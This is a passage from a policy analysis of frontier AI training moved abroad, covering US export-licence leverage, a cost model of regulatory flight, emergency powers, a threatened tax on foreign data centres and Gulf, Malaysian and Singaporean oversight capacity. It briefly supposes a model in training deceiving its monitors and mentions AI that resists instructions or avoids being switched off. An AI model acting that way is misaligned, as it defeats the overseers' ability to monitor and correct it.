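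### Leverage, staff and verification

BIS has the most leverage before it approves a shipment. If it revoked the licence for 100,000 chips already running in Abu Dhabi, the chips would keep working, although using them may then be illegal. But frontier training runs keep growing, so a site that stopped receiving chips would soon be too small for the largest of them. Each new generation of chips gives BIS another chance to set terms, and a company that broke its promises could expect BIS to refuse its next licence.

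The 2026 exemptions reduce this leverage over the American developers most likely to train frontier models. The companies on the Emirati list and American companies in the five newly restricted countries can order the next generation of chips without applying for a licence. BIS could restore its leverage by amending the list or making a place on it depend on safety duties. It wouldn't need to consult the public first, but it would be taking a benefit away from companies that had invested billions of dollars in reliance on it, which would be harder than setting the condition before construction.

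BIS also has limited money and staff. Its 2024 budget was about $191 million, less than half of what Epoch AI estimates it cost to train Grok 4, and it had about a dozen export control officers abroad to check goods of every kind. One of its posts is in the Emirates. BIS has little expertise in testing models, but it could rely on CAISI. A narrow licence condition would create few cases, but each would be technically difficult.

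Officials could check some duties more easily than others. An export control officer who visits with the host's cooperation can count servers, inspect locks and compare serial numbers with shipping records. CAISI can test a finished model without a visit. A duty to report training runs is harder to enforce, because a developer could describe a run as experiments or split it between sites. BIS could still compare the reports with the chips it knows about. If a company had 100,000 H100s abroad and reported no large run for a year, officials would have reason to ask how it had used them.

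The remote access rule offers a way to deal with a data centre that won't answer. Under a similar presumption for safety, an operator that refused to admit an assessor or hand over security logs could receive no more chips until it complied. This would put pressure on an Emirati operator that American courts can't easily reach, but it would not reveal an accident that both the operator and the developer wanted to hide.

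### The effect on host countries

Washington also uses chips to reward allies. The Emirates gained their new status after fighting alongside the United States against Iran, and the US government cited their investments in American industry among its reasons for the July rule. Officials would have to weigh a safety condition against these aims. Those negotiating over military bases may be unwilling to delay chip exports because an AI developer has not finished its tests.

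Host governments might also resist US oversight. G42 markets "sovereign AI", computing that foreign governments can use while keeping legal and political control. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that American ownership would "fatally compromise" this pitch, because US law could then apply to its customers' data. Inspections by American officials would raise the same objection in a milder form. Some hosts could turn to Chinese suppliers, although these have less to offer for frontier training. Protests from allies and industry helped to end the AI Diffusion Rule, which had taken years of work on chip controls to produce.

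Gulf states have already accepted American terms on security, customers and reporting in exchange for chips. A safety requirement that falls mainly on the American developer would burden them less than a cap on their imports or a demand to sell their national AI company. Safety terms could also help a host that wants to reassure foreign customers. Washington is willing to press harder on diversion to China. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the government could use import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion.

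The administration's voluntary approach to AI safety is the more immediate obstacle to safety conditions on export licences. Requiring safety tests only at foreign sites would break with that approach, although it would also give companies a reason to train in the United States, which the administration might welcome. Officials could try a limited version when G42's exemption ends on April 6, 2027, by making renewal conditional on reporting thefts of model weights and announcing large training runs.

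## Would leaving pay, and could Washington prevent it?

No American safety law prohibits the San Francisco company from training in Abu Dhabi, and a company on the Emirati list needs no licence to send its chips there. Whether it would move to escape a rule depends first on what the move would save. Any comparison requires assumptions, but a worked example can show which ones determine the result.

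### A gigawatt site and three rules

Suppose the company earns $20 billion a year and must choose between a one-gigawatt data centre in Texas and one abroad, either of which it would use for five years. Figures from India suggest a cost of roughly $25 billion per gigawatt. Mint's *Trump threatens 'tremendous tax' on US firms building data centres abroad* reports that the Indian government expects data-centre capacity to grow from about 1.6 gigawatts to nearly 8 by 2030, with $70 billion of investment under way and another $90 billion announced. The estimate is crude, because the money and the capacity may belong to different projects and the investments may not include all the chips.

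The company would have to pay for a site in Texas too, so only the extra cost of building abroad counts against the move. If building abroad costs 10 percent more, the extra cost is $2.5 billion. If the foreign site also opens a year later than the Texan one, and a year's delay to the company's best models costs it a tenth of its annual revenue, that adds $2 billion. The move would then cost $4.5 billion in all, provided the company keeps its American customers and its reputation.

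The savings depend on the number and size of the training runs. A run that used a gigawatt for 100 days would need nearly eight times as much electricity as training Grok 4 did. If training cost rose in proportion, the run would cost about $4 billion. A developer that did two such runs a year would complete ten over the site's five-year life.

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates what safety rules would cost AI developers. The blog post starts from the annual budgets of two nonprofits that test AI models, which it puts at $5 million for METR and $15 million for Apollo Research. It allows $25 million for a large company to do similar work, about 0.1 percent of the $25 billion to $75 billion it guesses a future model would cost to train. People who work at AI companies suggested 1 percent instead, because most of the burden would be complexity,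 staff and delay. The post adds perhaps another 1 percent for outside audits and chip tracking. These percentages fall as training runs get more expensive. The same $25 million would have been about 5 percent of the estimated cost of training Grok 4.

We assume that publishing and reporting cost 0.1 percent of a $4 billion training run, or $4 million, and that testing before release, including audits, costs 2 percent, or $80 million.

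A power to halt training, by contrast, costs a company nothing unless officials use it. A six-month halt would waste $2.5 billion of the idle site's five-year value, and releasing the model late would cost another $1 billion in revenue. If the company expects officials to halt one run in ten, the power costs it an average of $350 million per run.

The last column of the table assumes that the company already has a gigawatt data center abroad, which it built there for the electricity. Training at that site then adds only the cost of extra staff and data transfers, say $100 million over five years.

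| Rule that the move would escape | Cost of the rule over ten runs | New site abroad (extra cost $4.5 billion) | Existing site abroad (extra cost $100 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing and reporting | $40 million | Stay | Stay |
| Testing before release | $800 million | Stay | Move |
| Power to halt, used on one run in ten | $3.5 billion | Stay | Move |
| Power to halt, used on one run in five | $7 billion | Move | Move |

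With these numbers, no company would build a data centre abroad just to avoid paperwork or testing. A government power to halt training runs could justify building one if the company expected officials to stop more than about one run in eight. If the company already had a data centre abroad, avoiding a testing rule alone would make it worthwhile to train there.

Ten runs is a high estimate. The power needed for a frontier run has roughly doubled every year. At that rate, the site would have only a quarter of the power needed for a frontier run after two years. If it hosted four frontier runs, escaping the harshest halt power in the table would save $2.8 billion, and building abroad would no longer pay.

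The assumption that the foreign site would open a year later matters just as much, and the delay could instead fall on the domestic site. IBTimes UK's *Can Trump Actually Impose a 'Tremendous Tax' on US Tech Firms* (2026) reports that Loudoun County in Virginia voted in November 2026 to pause final action on certain data centre applications for up to 12 months. On the assumptions above, a year's wait costs $2 billion, more than twice as much as testing all ten runs. If the foreign site opened a year before the domestic one instead of a year after, the net cost of building abroad would fall from $4.5 billion to $500 million. Avoiding the $800 million cost of testing would then be enough to justify building abroad. Power shortages and local opposition at home can therefore make a company's choice of site depend on rules that would not otherwise affect it.

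All the savings in the table also assume that moving the chips abroad avoids the rule, which is rarely true of the laws now in force. Moving would save almost nothing on California's reporting duties or the EU's testing duties. A halt order addressed to the San Francisco company would still bind it if the statute covered training abroad, and a court could punish executives who ignored it. Moving would help the company only because the statute's reach would be uncertain and American officials couldn't enter the building and switch off the chips.

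Escaping a market-based rule means giving up customers. If half the company's revenue came from the United States, and 40 percent of that from California, New York and Illinois, leaving those three states would cost it $4 billion a year in revenue. Over five years, the lost revenue would be nearly three times the largest saving in the table.

### The case for flight

Under the theory of regulatory flight, developers might move training abroad even if they saved little on each run. The theory is based on competition between governments for investment and between developers, which fear that a rival under lighter rules will overtake them. A small cost may then matter more than its share of the budget suggests, because only some competitors bear it.

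In *AI regulation*, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025) argue that governments use AI, privacy and intellectual property law to promote national interests, while companies behave strategically and sometimes try to shape the rules in their favour. Governments therefore face a trade-off between arbitrage and fragmentation. Companies can avoid a law that applies only at home by moving abroad, but extending the law abroad can leave them under several conflicting regimes at once. Groups of countries with similar interests may harmonise their rules, but Lancieri et al. also expect pressure towards isolation because the stakes are so high.

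People who worked on computing power as a tool of regulation had raised the concern earlier. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposed that cloud providers help governments enforce AI rules. It warned that providers and developers might relocate to places with lower standards, or might only move their workloads there, which is the cheaper option in the table. Its main remedy was international harmonisation, and it left open how governments could encourage companies to stay. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024), published the same month, presents a game-theory model of users, AI companies and regulators. It lists relocation among the choices the model leaves out, and suggests treating regulatory blocs as islands that compete with one another.

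These works and the forecasts explain why flight could happen, but they don't measure it. Yew and colleagues cite Konstantinos Komaitis's prediction that burdensome British regulation would push hosting companies to move their servers abroad. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* describes industry testimony warning of founders leaving for the United States or Dubai in search of "regulatory clarity", which the paper says is often a euphemism for minimal oversight.

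Competition can also raise standards. According to *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Genschel and Plümper found in 1997 that regulatory competition and international cooperation can increase regulation. The best-known mechanism is what the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the Brussels effect. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes it, a global company facing many regimes complies with the strictest, then lobbies other governments to adopt the same rules because its compliance spending has become a barrier to competitors.

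The Brussels effect partly applies to frontier training. A developer spends billions on one model and sells it in many countries, so testing that model once to the highest standard is cheaper than training a second for lenient markets. But the effect works only if the strict market is worth keeping, and a developer can withhold a single model from Europe. It also doesn't cover models that the developer uses only internally. Moving training abroad is therefore most plausible when the model is for internal use or when the rules apply only where training happens.

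### Could a whole company leave?

The most detailed argument against flight concerns a company leaving the US entirely, a more drastic step than moving a training run. In *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, a 2026 post, the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research considers a developer that wants to free itself from the US government, perhaps because of restrictive federal rules or political pressure. The developer would have to move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property abroad. Redwood argues that the president could easily prevent this and probably would, so companies can't credibly threaten to leave as a bargaining tactic.

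The argument starts with where the chips are. Redwood says that Microsoft, Amazon and Google, the main suppliers of computing power to frontier developers, have almost all their AI data centres in the United States. Moving those chips abroad would count as an export. Smugglers move chips in batches of a few thousand, while a frontier company would need millions. The premise that the chips are mostly in the United States is strong today, although Redwood says it found no good estimates of where each company's computing power is located.

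A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* points out that beyond about two years, the location of today's hardware matters little compared with where companies install new chips. But US export law also covers new chips, wherever they are made, so Washington could still cut off a departing company's supply. That control over new chips supports Redwood's argument better than the location of existing chips does.

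The second premise concerns money. A company under US sanctions would lose American investors and banks, and any foreign bank that wants to do business in the United States. A LessWrong commenter puts 2025 venture capital investment at $340 billion in the United States, about 60 percent of the world total, and $58 billion in Europe. At $25 billion per gigawatt, Europe's total would pay for about two one-gigawatt data centres. Gulf governments could finance a developer without venture capital, but they depend on Washington for chips and defence.

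Redwood's claim that taking intellectual property abroad would be illegal is weaker. A commenter replied that model weights don't appear to be subject to export restrictions, which is now largely right for ordinary commercial models. To restrict them, the government would first have to issue an order, as it did to Anthropic. Staff face even fewer restrictions. Redwood accepts that researchers can probably move abroad, as some from Meta and Google DeepMind have done to join the French developer Mistral, but argues that they couldn't rebuild a frontier company without its chips, money and secrets.

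### Emergency powers

Redwood relies on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 for everything export controls don't cover. The president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from outside the United States. He can then block or prohibit transactions involving property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. He doesn't need Congress's approval. Wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison.

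The San Francisco company could hardly leave without such transactions, since it would lease land or servers from an Emirati operator, buy Emirati electricity and pay Emirati contractors. The president could prohibit any of these. President Biden used IEEPA in 2023 to restrict American investment in Chinese chip and AI companies, so presidents can use the law to stop money from leaving the country as well as to punish foreigners.

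The president would face two legal difficulties in using the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to stop a developer from leaving. First, the law requires a foreign threat, and an American company's wish to leave isn't one. The president would have to argue that a foreign government might seize or misuse the company's models, though courts seldom question such findings. Second, IEEPA exempts information and informational materials. In 2020 judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok. A developer could argue that model weights are information too, which no court has decided. The exemption would not protect a lease, a bank transfer or a shipment of servers.

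In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held that IEEPA does not authorise the president to impose tariffs. Redwood considers the ruling irrelevant to blocking a company's departure, because tariffs are taxes and blocking a departure would be an outright restriction. That distinction is sound, since IEEPA is ordinarily used to prohibit transactions.

### A company that moves only its training

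Redwood's last premise is political will. It cites the administration's description of AI dominance as a national security imperative in the July 2025 AI Action Plan, the government's 10 percent stake in the chipmaker Intel, and efforts to speed up domestic data centre construction. One July 2025 order directed three federal departments to authorise data centres on suitable federal land, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025).

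Commenters objected that the same administration allows chip sales to China and data centres in the Gulf. Redwood's author replied that this was weak evidence of a more permissive government, and gave three reasons why Washington would treat a departing company more harshly than a chip exporter. Chip exports earn profits that stay in the United States, they make other countries depend on American technology, and Washington can restrict them later, whereas it can hardly force a company to come back.

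Redwood's reasons are persuasive for a company that moves its headquarters, but they suggest that the government would tolerate a company that stays American and only trains abroad. The profits would still go to an American company, the foreign data centre would spread American technology, and Washington could refuse the company the next generation of chips. In July 2026 the government went further and exempted eight American companies from licences in the Emirates.

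Redwood discusses gradual moves only briefly. It expects a backlash if a company slowly shifts staff and data centres abroad, and cites the Biden administration's caps on overseas computing power as a sign that Washington would discourage this. But the Trump administration dropped the caps, so they show only that the Biden administration was willing to set a limit.

A developer that trains models abroad but keeps its bank accounts, investors, managers and customers in the United States is still exposed to fines, prosecution and export bans. If Congress required it to test models trained in Abu Dhabi, Washington would have ample means to punish a refusal. But officials might not know the developer had refused, and IEEPA neither helps them find out nor requires any testing.

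Moving partly abroad could also prepare a company to move entirely. Each year that it adds capacity abroad, it depends less on chips that the government could physically hold in the United States. Leaving later would still be costly because the company would need new chips and access to banks, but Washington would have to act against a company already operating elsewhere.

### The threatened tax on foreign data centres

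On 20 November 2026, President Trump threatened to penalise the partial move, in which American companies build data centres abroad. *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he first told a White House news conference that companies would not be allowed to do this, then said that they could, but "we're going to put a tremendous tax on them". He said that China would otherwise take the data centres, and that he hadn't yet told his officials about the plan. He mentioned a project in Finland, where Google had announced a €13 billion investment over two years, part of it in clean energy.

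Trump gave no rate, date or legal basis for the tax he floated on U.S. companies building data centres overseas. The Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, and Bragg (2026), in *Trump floats major tax on U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas*, notes that he didn't say whether he would ask it for approval. A tariff wouldn't fit because, as IBTimes UK points out, tariffs generally apply to imported goods, and a data centre in Finland isn't an import. The president also can't use IEEPA to impose a tariff after the ruling in *Learning Resources*.

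The president has firmer legal grounds for banning a foreign data centre than for taxing it. BIS could restore licence requirements for American companies and refuse the licences, and IEEPA allows the president to prohibit transactions if he can identify a foreign threat. Either step would contradict recent policy, since the remote access rule that BIS issued earlier the same week lets American companies send chips to Malaysia and four other newly restricted countries without a licence.

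TechRadar's *'We're going to keep it all in this country'* reported on 23 November that the threatened tax was not in force. A week later, Perfil's *Donald Trump amenaza con nuevos impuestos a los centros de datos* still described it as a possibility and quoted a correspondent who said Congress would have to decide. The new Congress takes office in January 2027.

If Congress did pass a tax, it could change the comparison more than any safety law. A 20 percent charge on the $25 billion site would add $5 billion to the cost of building abroad, raising it above the saving from even the harshest halt power in the table. A company that went abroad for electricity would pay the same tax as one that went to avoid a rule.

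The tax's effect on flight would depend on details that Trump left out. BusinessToday's *'Tremendous tax'* notes that he didn't say whether existing sites would be taxed, and ACS's *Australian data centre builds face Trump tax threat* raises the same question about sites that American companies only lease. A tax on new construction alone would spare companies that already have capacity abroad, even though they can move a training run most cheaply. If leases were exempt, the San Francisco company could avoid the tax by renting a data centre that an Emirati operator built.

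Faster construction at home would also weaken the reason to go. The day before Trump spoke, the Senate passed a bipartisan bill to speed up permits for power plants and transmission lines, according to AP's *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*. The bill still needs House approval. If it brought the Texas site into service a year sooner, the company would gain $2 billion on the assumptions above, without any tax.

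## What host states can oversee

To learn what happens at the San Francisco company's site in Abu Dhabi, officials from California, Brussels and Washington would have to rely on the company's documents, remote tests or the host's help. The host government could find out much more if it wanted to.

### Four parts of capacity

To oversee a frontier training run, a host state needs legal power over training, technical staff who can judge a frontier model, access to the site and the developer, and a reason to use them. Strength in three of these doesn't make up for lacking the fourth.

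A host state has legal power over training if its officials can order a developer to report a training run, test a model or stop training. Laws on personal data or chip smuggling don't give officials that power, and neither does a law on how people use AI inside the country, since a developer can train a model there and sell it elsewhere. Malaysia's proposed AI Governance Bill looks promising because, according to The Star's *AI ecosystem to get new legal framework* (2026), it would cover developers and the whole AI lifecycle. The law firm CMS found no AI-specific law in Saudi Arabia and no formal process to enact one, in its guide *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*.

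A host state needs technical staff who can provoke dangerous behaviour in a model, find flaws in a developer's own tests and judge whether an intruder could copy the weights. People who train models often have these skills, but a government benefits only if its officials can call on those people. The Emirates announced a university devoted to AI in 2019, according to The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026). Lianhe Zaobao's *马国拟明年初提呈AI法案 砂推介首款自研AI晶片* (2026) reports that Malaysia had set up an AI safety institute by October 2026.

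The host state controls the building, where an inspector can count servers and check locks. The code, the test results and the people who understand the run are mostly in San Francisco or on the company's network, so access to the site alone reveals little about the model. The host can also lack basic facts about who uses the site. In November 2026, Malaysia's trade ministry did not yet have details of data centres' customers in China, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026).

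Developers also have good reason to keep host officials out, because an official with enough access to examine a model may be able to copy it. Jesse Marks, who runs the consultancy Rihla Research & Advisory, told EnterpriseAM that whoever controls a data centre can in theory see what runs inside it. The US Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) describes strict requirements on physical and remote access, which protect the weights but could also exclude a Qatari safety inspector.

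Host states may also have little incentive to act. A host that demands tests or halts a training run may lose the next data centre to a neighbour, and most of the people a dangerous model could harm live elsewhere.

| Host | Legal power over training | Technical staff | Access | Reason to act | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | No general AI statute as of 2025 | Strong in research, but no public body known to test foreign developers' models | A state-linked company operates the main campus | Weak, because a state fund owns shares in developers | EnterpriseAM, The National |
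| Saudi Arabia | No AI-specific law | An AI authority that writes guidance | State-backed operator, but a draft law would give up control of some sites | Weak, because state-controlled investors own the operator | CMS, EnterpriseAM |
| Qatar | No general AI statute as of 2025 | No public body known to test frontier models | US terms restrict entry, and BIS monitors them | Weak, because the state owns an AI company and a stake in Anthropic | US Department of Commerce, EnterpriseAM |
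| Malaysia | Bill due in early 2027 | New safety institute | Disclosure of chips and power planned | Mixed, because it wants investment and fears US penalties | The Star, Lianhe Zaobao, The Straits Times |
| Singapore | No general AI statute as of 2025 | Safety institute that tests models | Security duties for large operators, voluntary model tests | Mixed, because it sells reliability and also invests in developers | Cybersecurity Act, published AI frameworks |

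### The Gulf states

The Emirates have more technical talent than most host states. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute has trained its own language models, the Falcon series, so some state employees know what a large training run involves. But the 2024 national AI charter sets out principles without penalties, and as of 2025 no Emirati statute required a developer to announce a training run or test a model. G42 has published a safety framework for frontier models, but it can change that framework at any time.

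Emirati officials police data centres when Washington asks them to. EnterpriseAM reports that they work with the American export control officer in the country to stop smuggling networks from diverting US technology. The state can therefore supervise this industry when its chip supply is at stake, but nobody has yet made that supply depend on how developers train their models.

Saudi Arabia has produced a good deal of guidance. In September 2026 its data and AI authority issued a national framework for identifying, assessing, treating and monitoring AI risks. *Saudi Arabia strengthens AI governance with unified risk framework* (Elshaeri, 2026) describes it as a common method for agencies and companies. A month earlier, the cabinet approved the statute of a UNESCO-sponsored AI centre in Riyadh, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Cabinet Establishes Legal Framework for the International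 Center for AI Research* (2026). The centre's aims, as listed in Okaz's *الغامدي*, are research, awareness of ethics, training and policy advice, and do not include testing models.

The Saudi rules with real force concern personal data and carry fines of up to 5 million riyals (about $1.3 million), which can double for repeat violations. Companies must report a breach within 72 hours, and a proposed amendment would require this even if the breach was unlikely to hurt anyone, according to National Law Review's *Saudi Arabia Proposes Significant Data Protection Changes* (2026). A developer would have to tell the Saudi authorities if an intruder took personal data from its training set, but probably not if the intruder took only the weights, unless the weights revealed personal data.

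Qatar had published AI guidelines by 2025, and its central bank had set rules for financial firms, but neither covered frontier training. Under Qatar's November 2026 chip deal, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will monitor compliance with the security and customer checks. BIS is therefore the agency most likely to ask questions at a Qatari site, and it will ask who has access and who is renting the chips.

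### Malaysia and Singapore

Malaysia comes closest to proposing a law on what frontier models might do. Its bill, which was out for consultation from 10 to 31 July 2026, would replace 2024 guidelines that impose no specific legal liability, according to Báo Mới's *Quốc gia Đông Nam Á ra đạo luật riêng đầu tiên* (2026). In October, the digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, told parliament that duties would depend on the harm a system could do as well as on the industry that uses it (Sada Elbalad, *ماليزيا تطرح مشروع قانون لحوكمة الذكاء الاصطناعي أمام مجلس النواب*). Later that month he said the bill would help deal with AI that acts against human instructions or avoids being switched off (Astro Awani, *RUU Tadbir Urus AI tangani risiko autonomi, penyalahgunaan identiti*).

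He also told parliament that the most capable and autonomous systems must have testing, monitoring and human oversight in place before anyone expands their use. That wording concerns use, so the duty might never apply if the San Francisco company trained a model in Malaysia and ran it only in California. The final text could cover training explicitly, but the government doesn't plan to present the bill until early 2027.

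Enforcement will also take time. The new safety institute will work on safety standards, risk assessment and incident reporting. In The Straits Times' *Malaysia plans to tighten regulation of AI tech*, Gobind says the government's current priority is to set up competent oversight bodies, which suggests they aren't ready.

Malaysia is planning a data centre law separate from its AI bill. On 12 November 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the law would require operators to disclose how much electricity they use and how many AI chips they import. The government also wants to know who operates each site and which big technology companies are behind it. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) reports that 55 of 117 approved projects had begun operating. Johari's main aim was to stop traders from importing American chips and quietly re-exporting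 them. The disclosure requirement will cover only chips under US export controls, which include those an American developer would use for a frontier training run.

Officials could use these figures to spot a large cluster, but would learn little about what it is doing. A site with 100,000 H100s draws roughly 150 megawatts, including cooling. Newer chips use about twice as much power each, so 50,000 of them would give the same reading. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* criticises the plan on these grounds and for its lack of physical audits. Officials may also be unable to identify the customer. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told the Straits Times that most operators have signed confidentiality agreements, and that companies which rent out only space and power may not know who ultimately uses the chips. Malaysian records of a frontier run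 could therefore show only chip imports and high electricity use.

Singapore is the best-prepared host of the five and has the most experience of testing. Its government built a voluntary testing toolkit, AI Verify, and in 2024 designated a research centre at Nanyang Technological University as its AI safety institute, which has tested models jointly with counterparts abroad. A 2024 amendment to the Cybersecurity Act provides for major data centre and cloud operators to have security duties and report incidents. Singapore also rations land and power. It paused new data centres from 2019 to 2022, then chose among applicants partly on energy efficiency, and it could add safety conditions in the same way before construction. But it is the least likely of the five to host a frontier run, because in 2024 it planned only about 300 megawatts of extra capacity in the near term, less than a third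 of the single cluster that OpenAI and its partners are building in Abu Dhabi.

### What Britain's institute can and cannot compel

The UK AI Security Institute has a technical team of more than 100 people, the kind of staff most host states lack. It began in 2023 as a government taskforce with £100 million. It has tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, some of them before release.

No statute gives the institute power over developers. It can't make a company hand over a model, announce a training run, delay a release or let inspectors into a data centre, even one in Britain. It can test anything the public can use, study models whose weights are public, publish what it finds and advise ministers. Developers cooperate with it because the tests are useful to them and because refusing might encourage Parliament to legislate.

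The institute's access depends on developers' consent, so training abroad does not reduce it. The institute has examined American models without any authority over American sites. A Gulf state could do the same fairly quickly by hiring good testers and asking developers for access. But developers might be less willing to share an unreleased model with a government whose companies build their own models.

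### Saudi Arabia's draft law on foreign-governed data centres

Saudi Arabia has considered giving up part of its authority over data centres to attract them. In April 2025 its communications regulator opened a consultation on a draft Global AI Hub Law. According to Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025), the law would create "data embassies", private data centres that host a foreign entity's data, applications, infrastructure and services under a foreign country's laws.

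Data embassies began with Estonia, which agreed with Luxembourg in 2017 to keep data there under Estonian control, according to Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies*. The site holds copies of Estonia's core government databases, and Luxembourg's officials can't enter without Estonian approval. Saudi Arabia's draft law is much broader. O'Connell notes in *KSA* that AI appears only in the draft's title and that the text refers to "advanced technologies". According to Yates, in *Saudi Arabia Unveils Draft AI Law*, the draft aims to make the kingdom a hub for developing AI systems, so training is well within its purpose.

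DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia Introduces a Draft Global AI Hub Law* and Middle East Briefing's *Saudi Arabia Invites Global Feedback on Draft Global AI Hub Law* describe the three kinds of hub in the draft.

| Hub | Who runs it | What it requires | Governing law | Could the San Francisco company train there? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private | A foreign government alone | Treaty-like agreement between the two states | The foreign government's | No, unless its government did the training |
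| Extended | An authorised company | The same, plus an agreement with the operator | The foreign government's | Yes, if Washington signed an agreement |
| Virtual | A Saudi service provider | Approval from the Saudi regulator | A designated foreign state's | Yes, as the provider's customer |

In an extended hub under American law, most Saudi rules would not apply to what the company did inside, though it would still have to meet standards on cybersecurity and data protection. American law would apply instead, but federal law imposes almost no duties on training, so the company would face few rules from either government at the site. Its duties under Californian and EU law would remain.

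The agreement could also help oversight, because Washington could insist on written Saudi consent to US inspections before the first chip arrived. The hub might also affect how American courts read a federal statute. In *Rasul v. Bush* (2004), the Supreme Court refused to apply the presumption that federal statutes don't apply abroad to prisoners' petitions from Guantánamo Bay, where a lease gives the United States complete jurisdiction and control. A hub run by the US government might support a similar argument. A commercial hub probably wouldn't, because a Saudi law accepting American jurisdiction isn't evidence of what Congress intended.

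Virtual hubs carry more risk. If Saudi Arabia designated a state with hardly any AI rules, a provider could offer customers service under that state's law, and the state would have no officials in Riyadh to enforce those rules.

CMS reports that Saudi Arabia has not enacted the draft law, and EnterpriseAM notes that no Gulf state yet has a data embassy of its own abroad. One motive for the law may also have weakened. Computer Weekly reported in May 2025 that analysts and industry insiders expected the law to help Saudi Arabia obtain restricted American chips, but Nvidia announced a deal for 18,000 of them while the law was still a draft.

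### When the host is a shareholder

Abu Dhabi has financial interests in both computing clusters and AI developers. G42 is a partner, with OpenAI and Oracle, in Stargate UAE, the one-gigawatt cluster on the Abu Dhabi campus. MGX, the emirate's AI investment fund, has backed OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and helped lead Anthropic's $30 billion funding round in February 2026. In 2024 Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser, chaired G42, MGX and the council that steers Abu Dhabi's AI policy.

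The size of MGX's holdings is unclear. EnterpriseAM reports that no Gulf investor owns 5 percent of Anthropic, the stake at which the company would have had to name the investor in its October 2026 share listing documents. But even a 2 percent stake would be worth at least $30 billion at the valuation existing investors expected, $1.5 trillion or more. The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* puts the cost of the whole Abu Dhabi campus at over $30 billion, though that may not include all the chips.

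If Emirati testers found that a model in training had deceived its monitors, an order to stop the run would leave servers idle at the state's own campus. Publishing the finding could reduce the value of the state's shares. The officials making these decisions would answer to people accountable for both losses.

Ownership can help with oversight. Investors and operators can often get information by contract that a regulator would struggle to get by law, and a long-term shareholder doesn't want the developer to cause a disaster. But MGX has no known duty to pass on what it learns, and the public could lose far more than a shareholder, which can lose only what it invested. An independent regulator with its own budget and a duty to publish would reduce these problems, but none of the three Gulf states is known to have one for frontier AI.

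Qatar's sovereign fund and Singapore's, GIC, have invested in Anthropic. Qatar also owns QAI, one of the recipients of the newly approved chips. Saudi Arabia's state oil company, Aramco, has bought 49 percent of the AI company Humain, according to EnterpriseAM's *Offset growth*, and the state's investment fund also backs Humain.

The home state may also have a conflict of interest. An Abu Dhabi company, Aryam Investment 1, bought 49 percent of the Trump family's cryptocurrency venture for $500 million. Democratic lawmakers have asked whether the deal influenced chip approvals, and before winning Congress in November they said they would investigate. The sale doesn't prove that it did, but it makes it harder to rely on Washington to press Abu Dhabi for stricter supervision.

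### Leverage and a reputation for safety

Konstantin Pilz, a semiconductor researcher, told the AI newsletter Transformer that the country that houses the computing power gains influence over AI policy, including safety rules, copyright and who may use the chips. He presented this as a loss for the United States, but a host could use that influence to demand safer training.

A host state would have the most influence once the site was running. Before construction, a developer can make several countries compete for the site. Afterwards it can't move the buildings or the power lines, so the host can ask for more. In 1971 the economist Raymond Vernon called this shift in foreign investment the obsolescing bargain. The shift is weaker for AI because chips go out of date within a few years and Washington controls the replacements. Still, no developer would abandon a finished cluster because the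 host wanted incident reports, which take little effort to produce. A developer would, however, take a host's power to halt training runs into account before building its next site.

Reputation is the other incentive. Chiara Spina, a professor at the business school Insead, told The National that the Emirates could gain an advantage from data centres "which proved to be extremely safe". She was talking about scrutiny of American chips, so she mainly meant security against diversion. Developers will pay for security because their weights are worth billions. They have less reason to pay for a host that examines their models and might publish the failures.

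The US government is more likely to reward that kind of safety. June Park, a political economist at Singapore Management University, is quoted in EnterpriseAM as saying that Emirati compliance "may seem more legible to Washington" than Saudi compliance. She gives this, alongside defence ties, as one reason the Emirates won standing access to chips while Saudi Arabia has a licence that the US can revoke. The Emirates have thus already gained from a good record on smuggling. If Washington rewarded supervision of training in the same way, Gulf states would have a reason to compete on it.

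### The partner pledge of November 2026

On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting AI technology. The partners included the United Arab Emirates, Qatar, Singapore and the United Kingdom, but not Saudi Arabia or Malaysia. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to follow within days, according to *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (News, 2026). The declaration is part of Pax Silica, an American initiative launched in 2025 to secure the supplies needed for AI.

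Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces the declaration, which covers sensitive technologies, including software and knowledge, whose theft or illicit transfer would give hostile actors a military or intelligence advantage. It also covers critical infrastructure such as ports, energy supplies and communications networks. Model weights and the data centres that hold them would fit these descriptions, although the declaration names neither.

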